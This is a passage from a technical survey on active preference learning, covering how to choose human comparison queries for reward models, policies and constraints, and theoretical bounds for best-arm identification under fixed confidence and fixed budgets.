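The lowest-cost way to rule out an option may not involve the best one. In one of their examples, option 1 beats option 2 in 63% of comparisons and option 3 in 65%, while option 2 beats option 3 in 60%. If all options cost the same, the ideal learner compares option 1 with each of the others. If option 1 costs four times as much as the others, the ideal learner never compares it with option 3. It makes 63% of its comparisons between options 2 and 3, and the rest between options 1 and 2. Top-two sampling would not find this allocation because it always tests the leader.

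If every comparison takes the same effort and the weekend plans follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best plan is always the best one to compare the others with. For the ten plans with one close runner-up, the formula gives a characteristic time of about 1,060, compared with 528 for numerical differences and 865 for ratings.

Gharat and colleagues simulated votes from the four datasets with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Taking prices into account reduced the average cost by 2 to 6%, which is within the margins of error. Changing the stopping rule from the likelihood-ratio test to simple confidence intervals reduced the cost by 40 to 48% on three datasets and by 4% on the fourth.

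### Ordering every response or picking one

Developers often use people's comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores possible responses, and then train a language model to produce responses with high scores. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that designs for best-arm identification don't suit this purpose. Those designs concentrate on finding a single winner, whereas a reward model has to predict the right preference for every pair in the pool. Zhao and Jun therefore look for the allocation that achieves

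ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs x of xᵀH(λ, θ)⁻¹x/(xᵀθ)².

This is ψ* with the logistic matrix H, taken over every pair in the pool instead of only the pairs that include the best option. Dividing by the squared reward difference makes the learner estimate near-ties more precisely than lopsided pairs. Without this denominator, the learner keeps asking about pairs whose order is already clear. Suppose ten pairs depend on ten unrelated weights, and the reward difference is 1 in nine of them and 0.1 in the tenth. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a design that reduces all uncertainties equally needs 10/0.1² = 1,000 units of sampling, while a design that accounts for the differences needs 9 + 1/0.1² = 109.

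The objection to best-arm designs holds when nobody knows in advance which responses the reward model will score. During training, the language model produces many mediocre responses, and the reward model has to distinguish the better ones. An assistant helping someone choose from a fixed list of weekend plans doesn't face this problem, and would waste questions by ranking the plans that won't be chosen.

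When each prompt has only two responses, ordering them and picking the better one are the same task. The learner then has to solve thousands of small best-arm problems that share one θ. Most uses don't require getting every pair right, because picking the worse of two nearly equal responses does little harm.

Zhao and Jun prove that their first algorithm, which works in rounds, needs a number of labels proportional to ρ*, apart from logarithmic factors and the labels used in the warm-up. They also prove that the characteristic time is at least 8κρ*, where κ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest reward difference in the pool. This lower bound is 2ρ* if all differences are close to zero, the same relation as for Gaussian noise. It falls to 0.05ρ* if the largest difference is 5, so ρ* may greatly overstate the difficulty of pools that contain pairs with large reward differences. To get a valid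 error bound for the final reward model, the algorithm repeats all the questions from its main rounds, which would be useless if people simply repeated their earlier answers.

The second algorithm is a simpler greedy rule that queries the pair whose confidence interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 0.8 with a margin of 1.0, and another has an estimate of 0.1 with a margin of 0.6. The first is more uncertain, but its interval extends only 0.2 past zero, compared with 0.5 for the second, so the rule queries the second.

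Zhao and Jun compared the greedy rule with five baselines: random questions, the pair closest to a tie (uncertainty sampling), the pair with the widest margin, a D-optimal design, and selective sampling, which shuffles the pairs and takes the first one whose order is still unclear. They used Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, Nectar and UltraFeedback, all public preference datasets. A language model turned the text into features, and the learner fitted only the weights on those features, using 50 new labels at a time. On Anthropic's data, averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than every baseline. The D-optimal design did well early but improved slowly after that, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the greedy rule.

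The reward models also chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models judged the choices. On average, both judges preferred the greedy rule's choices to those of all five baselines, at each of three label budgets. Some differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the gains over the D-optimal design were smaller than those over selective sampling.

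### The case for and against near-ties

Fisher information and the denominator in ρ* both give more weight to near-ties, but a learner that queries only near-ties can leave most of θ poorly estimated. Zhao and Jun simulated 100 pairs with 15 features. Forty of these were hard pairs that, apart from their small reward differences, all varied in the same direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those 40 and learned little about the other directions. After 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer pairs than any other method, by a criterion based on estimated margins of error. A practical version of Zhao and Jun's first algorithm settled the most.

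People also take longer to decide when two options are nearly tied. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) models a decision as evidence that drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward difference, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. Choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, and larger differences lead to faster decisions. With the threshold that reproduces the choice probabilities in the table above, the average decision time is 0.25 units at a tie, 0.19 at a difference of 2 and 0.10 at a difference of 5.

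Response times can show how strong a preference is when the choices are nearly always the same. The study divides the average choice, coded as +1 or −1, by the average decision time, and fits θ to these ratios by least squares. If all comparisons have a reward difference of 5, the information per answer is at least 0.099 in large samples, about 15 times as much as from the choice alone. In simulations based on three datasets of real choices and response times, this method made fewer errors than choice-only methods given the same total time.

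In the same simulations, a design that favoured near-ties did worse than one that ignored p(1 − p). The study gives two reasons: near-ties take longer to answer, and a learner that doesn't know θ can't reliably find them. The second is probably more important, because in the study's own model slower answers reduce the advantage of near-ties but don't reverse it. In that model, a comparison with a difference of 2 gives only 55% as much information per second of decision time as a tie with equally different features.

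Another objection, from Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, is that people answer ambiguous comparisons unreliably. They expect this both when two items are almost identical and when the items are so different that the person has no common basis for comparing them. Their method represents the person's ideal item as a point in feature space. It selects two items a moderate distance apart, on either side of the current estimate of that point, in the direction where the estimate is most uncertain. The learner can't predict the answer, but the true ideal point probably lies closer to one of the items, so the person can answer fairly easily.

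Nadagouda and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers, a simulated robot and one person's recorded choices between text summaries. On the summaries, the method predicted preferences about as well as one that evaluates every available pair, but selected questions much faster. The model assumes that people answer ambiguous comparisons unreliably, and these tests don't show whether they do.

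The Bradley–Terry model already treats the answer to an exact tie as a coin toss, so only unreliability beyond what the model predicts is a reason to avoid near-ties. Suppose a person answers some near-ties at random, without considering the options, but always considers them when the reward difference is 2. If the options' features differ by the same amount in both cases, near-ties still give more information per answer unless the person answers more than 35% of them at random. If the person instead answers 20% of all comparisons at random, the relative advantage of near-ties grows, because the information from a tie falls from 0.25 to 0.16 while the information at a difference of 2 falls from 0.105 to 0.045.

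Systematic errors are more serious than random ones because asking again doesn't correct them. If a person judges replies as if being longer were worth an extra 0.2, most of their answers will favor the longer reply even when the shorter one is better by less than 0.2.

Avoiding comparisons between nearly identical options loses little information, because their difference vector is short. However, logistic designs give the highest priority to comparisons between options that are very different but equally good, and Nadagouda and colleagues expect people to find the most dissimilar options hard to judge.

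## Does the approach extend from single options to policies?

The weekend plans, dishes and houses in the examples so far were single options. A robot or software agent instead follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. Policies fit the linear reward model too, so the theory of transductive designs applies to them in principle. In practice there are usually far too many policies to list, and the learner may not know which situations each policy leads to.

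### A policy as a list of expected counts

Suppose a robot vacuum can follow either of two policies. On an average run, the first spends 10 minutes in the kitchen, 3 in the hall and 1 in the bedroom, and the second spends 10, 1 and 3. If each minute in a room has a fixed value to the owner, a policy's value is found by multiplying the expected minutes in each room by the value of a minute there, then adding the results. In general, a policy π has a vector φ(π) of expected feature counts, and its value is φ(π)ᵀθ. The policies form the set Z of options. Queries can be about single states, such as a minute of vacuuming in the bedroom, or about trajectories, which are records of whole runs. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes each trajectory by how often it visits each combination of state and action.

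One policy spends two more minutes in the hall and two fewer in the bedroom than the other. Both spend most of each run in the kitchen, but they spend the same amount of time there, so its reward can't affect the choice, just as the attributes that the two houses shared couldn't. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that a state's reward is not worth asking about if all the policies that could still be best visit that state about equally often.

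If a minute in the hall is worth 1 more than a minute in the bedroom, the gap between the policies is 2. Elfving's theorem then gives ψ* = 4²/2² = 4, or about 24 ratings of single minutes at δ = 5%. A whole run contains more of each feature than a single minute, so if the owner could rate a run with no more noise, ψ* would be 1 and six ratings would be enough. But people may find a 14-minute run harder to judge.

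### Too many policies to list

With S states, A actions and H steps per run, there are A^(SH) policies that pick a definite action for each state at each step. For 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, that is about 10³⁰. This number matters less statistically than its size suggests, because a union bound depends only on its natural logarithm, about 69, and Maynard-Zhang and colleagues' result about neighbours removes most rivals from consideration. If the features are visit counts and every policy has some chance of being in every state at every step, two policies are neighbours only when they differ in the action for one state at one step, so each policy has only 150 neighbours.

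Computation is harder with policies. For a given θ, standard planning methods find the best policy without listing the others. But a learner that chooses its queries by experimental design also has to find the policies whose difference in value is most uncertain. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) explain that this problem is intractable in general, even when the learner knows how the environment behaves. They avoid it by drawing a random θ and computing the best policy for that θ, much as Thompson sampling does.

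### When the learner doesn't know the environment

A policy's expected counts depend on the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A learner that doesn't know these probabilities has to estimate them from episodes (complete runs).

Suppose two driving policies behave identically except on ice, where the first is better, and in fog, where the second is better. Both conditions are rare. The learner needs no data about ordinary driving, since both policies handle it the same way. But even if it knew exactly how well each policy does on ice and in fog, it couldn't choose between them without knowing which condition is more common.

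Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) analyse an example with this structure in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. The policies differ only in two states, which a run reaches with probability at most 3ε, and the learner must find a policy within ε of the best. Earlier algorithms estimated each policy's value separately, which gives a hardness of order 1/ε², or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. The hardness based on differences between policies, the counterpart of ψ*, is at most 15, but it covers only the rewards. If the learner needed to learn nothing else, about 32 episodes might suffice at δ = 5%. Narang and colleagues prove that learning the transitions as well takes at least (1/ε) log(1/(2.4δ)) episodes, or about 210.

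The PERP algorithm first learns how one reference policy behaves and then estimates only how the others deviate from it. The number of samples it needs is mainly the difference-based hardness, up to factors of H and logarithms, plus a term for learning about the reference policy. In contextual bandits, where an action doesn't affect which situation comes next, the learner can avoid the extra term.

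### Preparing for one reward or for every reward

Episodes in a simulator take up none of the person's time, so a learner may want to finish exploring before it asks anything. In reward-free exploration, it runs episodes without any information about rewards, and must then be able to produce a policy within ε of the best for any reward that someone specifies later. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, compare the number of episodes this takes with the number for a single reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best achievable rates for small ε are:

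| The learner prepares for | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One reward | H³SA/ε² |
| Any reward from a known class of moderate size | H³SA/ε² |
| Every possible reward | H³S²A/ε² |

With 100 states, preparing for every reward therefore takes about 100 times as many episodes as preparing for one. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave an upper bound with H⁵ in place of H³. Later algorithms reduced the H⁵ to H³, and Ridel and Cohen proved that no method can improve on H³ when the dynamics may change from step to step.

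The extra factor S arises because a learner preparing for every reward must estimate the whole distribution over S possible next states after each action. The error for the least favourable reward then shrinks only as √(S/n) after n visits. For a single reward, the learner needs only the average value of the next state after each action, and the error in that average shrinks as 1/√n. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, proved a bound of order (SAH⁴/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S), in which the extra S is added to log(1/δ). For extremely small δ, preparing for every reward therefore adds little to this bound.

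The saving for a known class of rewards is also limited, because Ridel and Cohen's guarantee contains a second term, H⁴S²A/ε. With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and a total reward per episode between 0 and 5, the term in the table is larger than this second term only when ε is below 0.02. The previous guarantee required ε to be below about 10⁻⁷.

In some environments, the worst-case numbers of episodes needed for one reward and for every reward differ only by powers of H. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* for environments where d features determine both the rewards and the transitions. Order d²H⁵/ε² episodes suffice for every reward, while even a single reward can require d²H²/ε².

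### Learning a limit instead of a reward

Sometimes the designer can write down the reward, and only the person's limits are unknown. A car should reach its destination quickly, which is easy to measure, but its passengers must also find the ride safe and comfortable. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies how to find the highest-reward option that satisfies a constraint when the reward is known but the constraint is not.

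An option x is acceptable if cᵀx ≤ 0, where c is an unknown vector of constraint weights and the scale puts the limit at zero. A query about x returns cᵀx plus noise. Lindner and colleagues derive a lower bound of 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) expected queries multiplied by

min over λ of max over x of xᵀA(λ)⁻¹x/(cᵀx)².

The maximum runs over the best acceptable option and every option with at least as high a reward. The formula resembles ψ*, but it replaces the gap with the distance to the constraint boundary, and the variance of a difference with the variance of a single option's value. The learner has to show that the option it recommends is acceptable and that every option with a higher reward is not.

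Take four driving styles that share no features:

| Journey time | Discomfort relative to the limit | 1/distance² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2 above | 0.25 |
| 22 minutes | 0.5 above | 4 |
| 25 minutes | 1 below | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.1 below | 100 |

The 25-minute style is the fastest acceptable one. Confirming this requires only the first three rows, whose values add up to 5.25, or about 31 ratings at δ = 5% in the small-δ limit. Determining whether each of the four styles is acceptable would take about 630 ratings, nearly all of them for the slowest style, which the car would never use.

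The learner doesn't know at the start which options it can ignore, so Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), rules options out in rounds, as RAGE does. It keeps a set of options whose acceptability is uncertain and whose reward is higher than that of any option known to be acceptable. In each round, it chooses the query allocation that minimises the largest uncertainty within this set, makes the queries, and updates the set from the answers. It stops when the set is empty. ACOL needs at most on the order of d/C² queries, up to logarithmic factors, where C is the distance from the boundary to the closest option. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

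One experiment tested whether ACOL ignores irrelevant features. The choice among d + 1 options depended on two that contained the same feature, one in an amount just below the limit and the other just above it. The other d − 1 options were clearly acceptable but had low rewards, and each had its own feature. As d grew, uniform sampling and a G-optimal design needed more queries, while the totals for ACOL and an oracle given the constraint stayed flat.

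Lindner and colleagues then applied the method to policies in a driving simulator. The options were precomputed controllers, described by expected feature counts such as time spent off the road or too close to another car. Controllers earned reward for keeping a target speed, and a simulated person answered yes or no when asked whether a controller was acceptable. ACOL needed about 10⁵ answers, fewer than any other method with a guarantee. A greedy version that reuses all its earlier answers needed about 10³ with narrower, hand-tuned confidence intervals. The tuned intervals come with no guarantee, although the method always found the right controller when they were above a certain width.

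At ten seconds per answer, 10⁵ answers would take one person about seven 40-hour weeks, and 10³ would take just under three hours. Both counts are valid only if errors are independent, but people tend to repeat their first answer. Each controller was a fixed sequence of 20 actions in a deterministic simulator, so asking about it again would mean showing the same drive. Independent answers would have to come from different passengers, who may not share the same limits, or from varied drives.

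Constraints may be easier to reuse than rewards. Lindner and colleagues compared a constraint with a penalty added to the reward in three scenarios: the original, one with a new goal (pulling over), and one with the road blocked. The constraint worked unchanged in all three, while the penalty needed a different weight each time. But this test used the true constraint. ACOL learns the constraint only as precisely as one choice requires, so its estimate may not be precise enough for the next choice.

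### Comparing what two policies do

When the reward is unknown, the learner can run two policies and ask which trajectory the person prefers. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) builds on top-two sampling with an algorithm called PSPL, which starts from existing comparisons and keeps a posterior over both the reward and the dynamics. Each round, PSPL draws twice from the posterior, computes the best policy for each draw, runs both policies and asks for a comparison. Russo's method redraws until the two candidates differ, but PSPL doesn't, so it increasingly compares two runs of the same policy as it becomes more certain.

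PSPL also models the rater's competence, using one parameter for how well the rater knows the true reward and another for how consistently the rater's choices follow their own view of it. After K rounds, PSPL's simple regret is at most of order √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithms. Reducing the regret to ε therefore takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² rounds. This is the same rate as reward-free exploration, but every round now includes a question to a person. With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.5, that is 200,000 questions, ignoring constants.

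The full bound is much smaller when there are many initial comparisons. One factor under its square root is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for 100 comparisons from a nearly perfect rater, regardless of how many states the comparisons cover. A learner is unlikely to get that much information about an environment with thousands of states from 100 comparisons, so the bound is a poor guide to how many questions existing data can replace.

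In two simulated control tasks, PSPL had lower regret than two earlier methods, only one of which also used the initial comparisons. Its regret fell further when the initial data came from a more competent rater. On an image-generation task, it reached a higher final reward than the earlier method that Agnihotri and colleagues could run at that scale. These experiments don't measure how many questions PSPL saves.

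Comparing single runs can also favour the wrong policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) gives an example in which a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action earns D with probability 1/D and slightly less than 1 otherwise. If D is 10 and the lower reward is 0.9, the risky action earns 1.81 on average. Yet a person who always prefers the run with the higher reward picks the safe one 90% of the time.

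Zhang and colleagues therefore ask people to compare the average quality of two batches of runs. In this example, the risky action wins 52% of comparisons with batches of seven and 88% with batches of twenty. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode, comparing actions at each step until it has identified the best one in every state. Its stopping rule is like those in best-arm identification. The algorithm never fits a reward model, whereas a learner that does can calculate the averages itself and doesn't need batches if the model is right.

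Schlaginhaufen and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry reward model with d known features. Each round, their basic algorithm draws reward weights θ at random, trains a policy for them, and compares one of its trajectories with one from the previous policy. In the version for pure exploration, the draws are centred on zero instead of on the current estimate, and are widest in the directions where the estimate is least certain. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this version finds a policy within ε of the best after on the order of κd³/ε² rounds, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)) and p is the probability that one trajectory is preferred to the other. With ten features and trajectory rewards that differ by at most 5, this is about 150,000/ε².

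A more practical variant gathers many pairs of trajectories before asking anything, then uses a greedy D-optimal design to choose which pairs to show. It stops choosing once the selected questions are as informative, by the determinant criterion, as asking about every pair once. The person can answer a whole batch without waiting for the system to retrain between questions.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with preferences generated from the task's own reward. The basic algorithm used at most 150 comparisons and performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, which received the true reward 4,915,200 times. The variant with optimal design needed the fewest comparisons of the versions they tested.

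The comparisons replaced readings of the true reward, but the algorithm still had to train in the simulator. It trained a policy in each of 30 rounds, with 30 training steps per round, while the baseline took 50 steps in total. If each step used the same amount of simulation, the preference-based method needed 18 times as much. The extra simulation is worthwhile when human answers are scarce and simulation is easy to run. However, balancing a pole is an easy task, and nobody has shown that 150 comparisons would be enough for a harder one.

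### Asking only when the choice is uncertain

A system already in use can also save questions by acting without asking whenever it knows what to do. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that meets a new situation in every round. Its algorithm, AURORA, keeps every preference function consistent with the answers so far and finds the best action under each. If the same action is best under all of them, AURORA takes it without asking. Otherwise, it asks an expert to compare two of the candidate actions.

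The number of questions over T rounds is at most of order min(T, D²/Δ²), leaving out logarithms and the number of actions. Here Δ is the smallest preference gap between the best action and any other, and D is the eluder dimension, which measures how many situations a learner can meet whose outcomes it can't predict from the earlier ones. With D = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is about 10,000 questions. That is 1% of a million rounds, but the bound still allows a question in every one of the first 10,000 rounds.

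No algorithm can always save questions, either. Sekhari and colleagues prove that every method whose worst-case regret grows only as √T needs on the order of T questions on some problem. In that problem, the gap is about as small as T rounds can resolve. If only some situations have small gaps, their bound grows with the number of rounds in which those situations occur.

AURORA extends to imitation learning, in which a learner acts over many steps with an expert's guidance. A separate copy handles each of the H steps, so the bound on the number of questions is H times as large. The expert compares two actions by how well things would go if the expert took over afterwards. From the answers, the learner can find the best action to take before handing over, which may be better than the expert's own choice. By choosing such actions at every step, the learner can outperform the expert. But the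 expert must be able to judge an action's long-term consequences. The results are also purely theoretical, with no measured savings.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) studies a related problem in which the learner queries a noisy expert directly instead of asking for comparisons. Its bound on the number of queries depends on how often the optimal policy reaches states where the best action is only slightly better than another. Such states don't add to the bound if only the learner or the expert would reach them. For example, a system learning to drive may end up in a ditch with two almost equally good ways out, but this doesn't increase the bound if the optimal policy would never end up there.

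## Where do the best algorithms and the known limits still differ?

The bounds for learning policies leave out constants and logarithms, so they give little idea of how many questions a person would have to answer. The theory is much more precise for a plain list of unrelated options, at least when the learner decides when to stop. The characteristic time T* gives the number of questions needed when δ is very small, but simulated totals at ordinary error rates were often at least twice as high. Part of the excess arises because the learner doesn't know the gaps in advance, and mathematicians quantified that part in September 2026. There is no equally complete theory for a fixed budget, and a July 2026 proof showed that one kind of complete theory is impossible.

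### The cost of not knowing the gaps

Even a learner that knew roughly how far each option trails the best would need on the order of H log(1/δ) queries to be confident in its choice. A real learner doesn't know whether an option that looks slightly worse is 0.5 or 0.05 behind, so it has to test at several levels of precision, and each test adds a chance of error.

For two options, R. H. Farrell showed in 1964 that an unknown and possibly tiny gap Δ can require on the order of (1/Δ²) log log(1/Δ) queries. The extra factor, log log(1/Δ), grows very slowly, from 1.5 at a gap of 0.01 to 2.6 at a gap of one millionth. With more options, the upper bounds for the best algorithms of 2013 and 2014 included such a factor for every option, while the general lower bound had none.

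Chen and Li (2016), in *Open Problem*, conjectured that the truth lies in between. They sort the options that are not best into groups by gap: from 1/2 up to 1, from 1/4 up to 1/2, and so on. Let H_k be the sum of 1/Δ² over group k, and p_k = H_k/H that group's share of the total. The gap entropy is

Ent = Σ p_k log(1/p_k).

It is zero when all the gaps fall in one group, and it equals the logarithm of the number of groups when they all contribute equally. Suppose 85 options trail the best one as follows:

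| Gap | Number of options | 1/Δ² for each | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| 1/16 | 1 | 256 | 256 |

Chen and Li conjectured that the number of samples needed is proportional to H(log(1/δ) + Ent), where Ent is the entropy. In this example, H is 1,024, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39, and log(1/δ) is 3.00 at δ = 5%. Including the entropy therefore raises the conjectured number of samples by 46% compared with H log(1/δ) alone.

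The entropy term comes from dividing the permitted error among the groups. If a learner allows error probability δ_k for group k, ruling out that group takes about H_k log(1/δ_k) queries, and the δ_k must sum to at most δ. The total number of queries is lowest when δ_k = δp_k, which gives a larger share of the error to groups that need more queries. The total is then H(log(1/δ) + Ent). In the example, each group gets a quarter of the 5%, and log(1/0.0125) is 4.38, which is the sum of log(1/δ) = 3.00 and Ent = 1.39 before rounding. Making δ_k shrink as 1/k², a common choice in elimination algorithms, would add about 2,140 units of sampling in the example instead of 1,420.

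This calculation assumes that the learner knows the H_k and rules out one group at a time. Chen and Li conjectured that no reliable method can beat the formula by more than a constant factor, whatever the gaps are. This limit would apply even to a method tuned to the problem's exact values, as long as the method stays reliable on all others. The comparison averages over every order in which the options could be listed, so a method can't gain by guessing the best option's position. They also conjectured that a single untuned algorithm matches the formula on every problem if the formula includes Farrell's term for the two closest options, (1/Δmin²) log log(1/Δmin).

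*Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification* (2016) came close to proving both conjectures. Its algorithm multiplied Farrell's term by further logarithms, and its lower bound covered only gaps that are powers of two and algorithms for which removing an option never increases the number of queries needed. Two groups then proved both conjectures in full at almost the same time. Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A Positive Resolution of the Gap-Entropy Conjecture*, used language models to suggest some of the mathematical arguments. Yao and colleagues verified their main theorems in Lean, a proof-checking program.

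### Why every reliable learner pays for the entropy

Ruling out an option in group k, where gaps are about 2⁻ᵏ, takes on the order of 4ᵏ answers. If the average number of queries per option in that group is α_k · 4ᵏ and α_k is small, the number of queries about a typical option will usually fall in a window around 4ᵏ. The windows of widely separated groups, such as one around 16 queries and another around 4,000, don't overlap.

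Aronow and colleagues then raise a typical option until it ties with the best, and give its old value to an option from a fixed reference group. The altered problem is the same whichever group the raised option came from, because it always has a tie at the top and lacks one option from the reference group. A learner that makes few queries can't easily distinguish the altered problem from the original. On the altered problem, the number of times the learner queries the raised option must therefore fall in each window with some minimum probability. The windows are disjoint, so these probabilities can't sum to more than 1, and only a limited number of groups can have a small α_k.

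The precise result is Σ exp(−8α_k) ≤ 1. If four groups have the same α, then exp(−8α) ≤ 1/4, so α is at least (log 4)/8, where log 4 is the entropy of the example.

The algorithm that matches the bound must work without knowing the H_k. Aronow and colleagues' version runs in stages, each with a hundred times the budget of the previous one. Within a stage, it works at an accuracy of 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on. At each level it finds an option close to the best and eliminates options only if enough of the others lie clearly below it. The error allowance for an elimination is proportional to the number of surviving options times 4ʳ, where 2⁻ʳ is the current accuracy. The learner can compute this product as it goes and uses it in place of the unknown H_k. If a stage runs out of budget, the next one starts again with all the options.

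### How much the entropy matters in practice

The entropy is small for short lists. The ten weekend plans with one close runner-up have an entropy of 0.55, while log(1/δ) is 3.00. According to Chen and Li, the entropy of n options is at most on the order of log log n. Extending the pattern in the table until the entropy reached 3.00 would take 20 groups and more than 360 billion options.

The constants are also too loose to predict actual query counts. The explicit lower bound of Yao and colleagues is H times the larger of 2kl(1 − δ, δ) and Ent/4. For the 86 options at δ = 5%, these are 5.30 and 0.35, so the entropy term doesn't raise the bound. The result is about 5,400 queries, which is weaker than the older bound of about 9,700 based on T*. Yao and colleagues describe the constants in their upper bounds as large and did not try to reduce them. The theorems settle how the number of queries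 grows as the gaps spread over more scales, which had been an open question for a decade, but they don't explain why Track-and-Stop needed 2.4 times the lower bound in a test with five options.

Finding out where to sample can take far more samples when the options' values are related. Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017), in *The Simulator*, prove for one such problem that the number of samples needed at moderate confidence is far above the limit for δ going to zero. As an extreme case, suppose a learner knows that one of 100 options is worth 1 and the other 99 are worth 0. Every answer about the good option is evidence against all 99 alternatives, so the ideal allocation puts every query there. T* is then 2, and T* log(1/δ) is about 6 queries at δ = 5%. But after six queries the learner has asked about at most six options, so there is at least a 94% chance that the good one isn't among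 them. Finding it would take about 50 queries on average even without noise. Confirming the answer takes longer than searching for it only when δ is extremely small.

### Dividing a fixed budget

When the number of queries is set in advance, the standard methods eliminate options on a fixed schedule. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) introduced Successive Rejects, which has K − 1 phases for K options. In each phase, the learner queries all the remaining options equally often and then drops the one with the lowest average. Sequential Halving, from 2013, drops about half of the remaining options in each phase, so it needs far fewer phases. In its original form, it ranks the options by the current phase's answers alone, whereas Successive Rejects also uses the answers from earlier phases.

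Neither method needs a confidence level or an estimate of the gaps. Successive Rejects only requires choosing how many answers each option should have by the end of each phase. The original schedule makes that number proportional to 1/s, where s is the number of remaining options.

Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, found a better timetable. The learner discards the best option only if its average is lower than those of all s − 1 rivals at once. That takes a larger coincidence when there are many rivals, so the early phases can manage with fewer answers. For Gaussian noise of variance 1, the probability of discarding the best option after m answers per option is at most

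exp(−m(s − 1)²/(2sH)).

Making this exponent equal in every phase gives numbers of answers proportional to 2s/(s − 1)². With ten plans and fifty questions, the two timetables are:

| Plans still in play | Answers per plan, original | Answers per plan, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 |

Khair and Komiyama judge a method by the problem on which its error falls most slowly, after allowing for H. For ten options and a large budget T, the balanced timetable keeps the error to about exp(−T/(12.7H)) on every problem, compared with exp(−T/(19.4H)) for the original. They also prove that no method, however adaptive, can guarantee better than exp(−T/(11.8H)). The balanced timetable achieves at least 11/12 of the best possible rate for any number of options, while the original achieves only about a quarter when there are very many options.

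A method with a guarantee for the worst problem can still do worse than another method on some problems. Khair and Komiyama compared the two timetables on twelve problems with between 31 and 80 options, with 10,000 runs each. The balanced one made fewer errors on ten of them, including a problem based on film ratings, where it cut the error from 24.9% to 18.3%. But on one artificial problem it raised the error from 5.0% to 15.9%. There it dropped its first option after 27 answers per option instead of 53, and left more queries than necessary for the final comparison.

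### The penalty for not knowing how hard the problem is

A learner with no fixed budget can make more queries when a problem is hard. With a fixed budget, it has to allocate its queries without knowing whether the budget is large or small for the problem. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that this uncertainty increases the error. Every method has some problem on which its error probability is at least on the order of exp(−cT/(H log K)), where c is a constant. A learner that knows H can avoid the log K factor.

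Carpentier and Locatelli proved that with a fixed budget, no method's error falls as exp(−T/H) on every problem, although many researchers had expected this rate by analogy with fixed confidence. Their proof uses K problems with different best options and different values of H. A learner that can't tell which problem it faces has to reserve some queries for each. The proof has a constant of 400 in the exponent, so it can't be used to plan a budget, but the sharper bounds of Khair and Komiyama can be compared directly with fixed confidence. To reach a small error probability δ, a learner that decides when to stop needs at most 8H log(1/δ) queries. With a fixed budget, every method needs at least 11.8H log(1/δ) on some problem with ten options, and about 21H log(1/δ) with a thousand.

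The penalty applies only to some problems. The guarantee for Successive Rejects depends on H₂, the largest value of k/Δ² over the options, where k is an option's rank. H₂ is never larger than H and can be smaller by a factor of about log K, in which case the two logarithms cancel. The penalty is unavoidable when H₂ and H are about equal. Carpentier and Locatelli associate this case with many options close to the best.

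### No single measure of difficulty

Under fixed confidence, no reliable method can beat T* on any set of values, and one method attains it on all of them. Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, asked whether any measure has both properties for a fixed budget. Such a measure exists for two options with Gaussian noise of known variance. In that case, the best method divides its queries in proportion to the options' standard deviations, regardless of the answers, and its error falls as exp(−T/T*).

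In *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, Degenne (2023) showed that the only candidate benchmark in general is the error of someone who knows the values and fixes the best division of queries in advance. He proved that no method matches this benchmark everywhere when there are two options with yes-or-no answers. For Gaussian noise, his proof applied only with at least e^(80/3) options, or about 380 billion. In July 2026, Goldberger proved the same result for three or more options with Gaussian noise, yes-or-no answers and other standard types.

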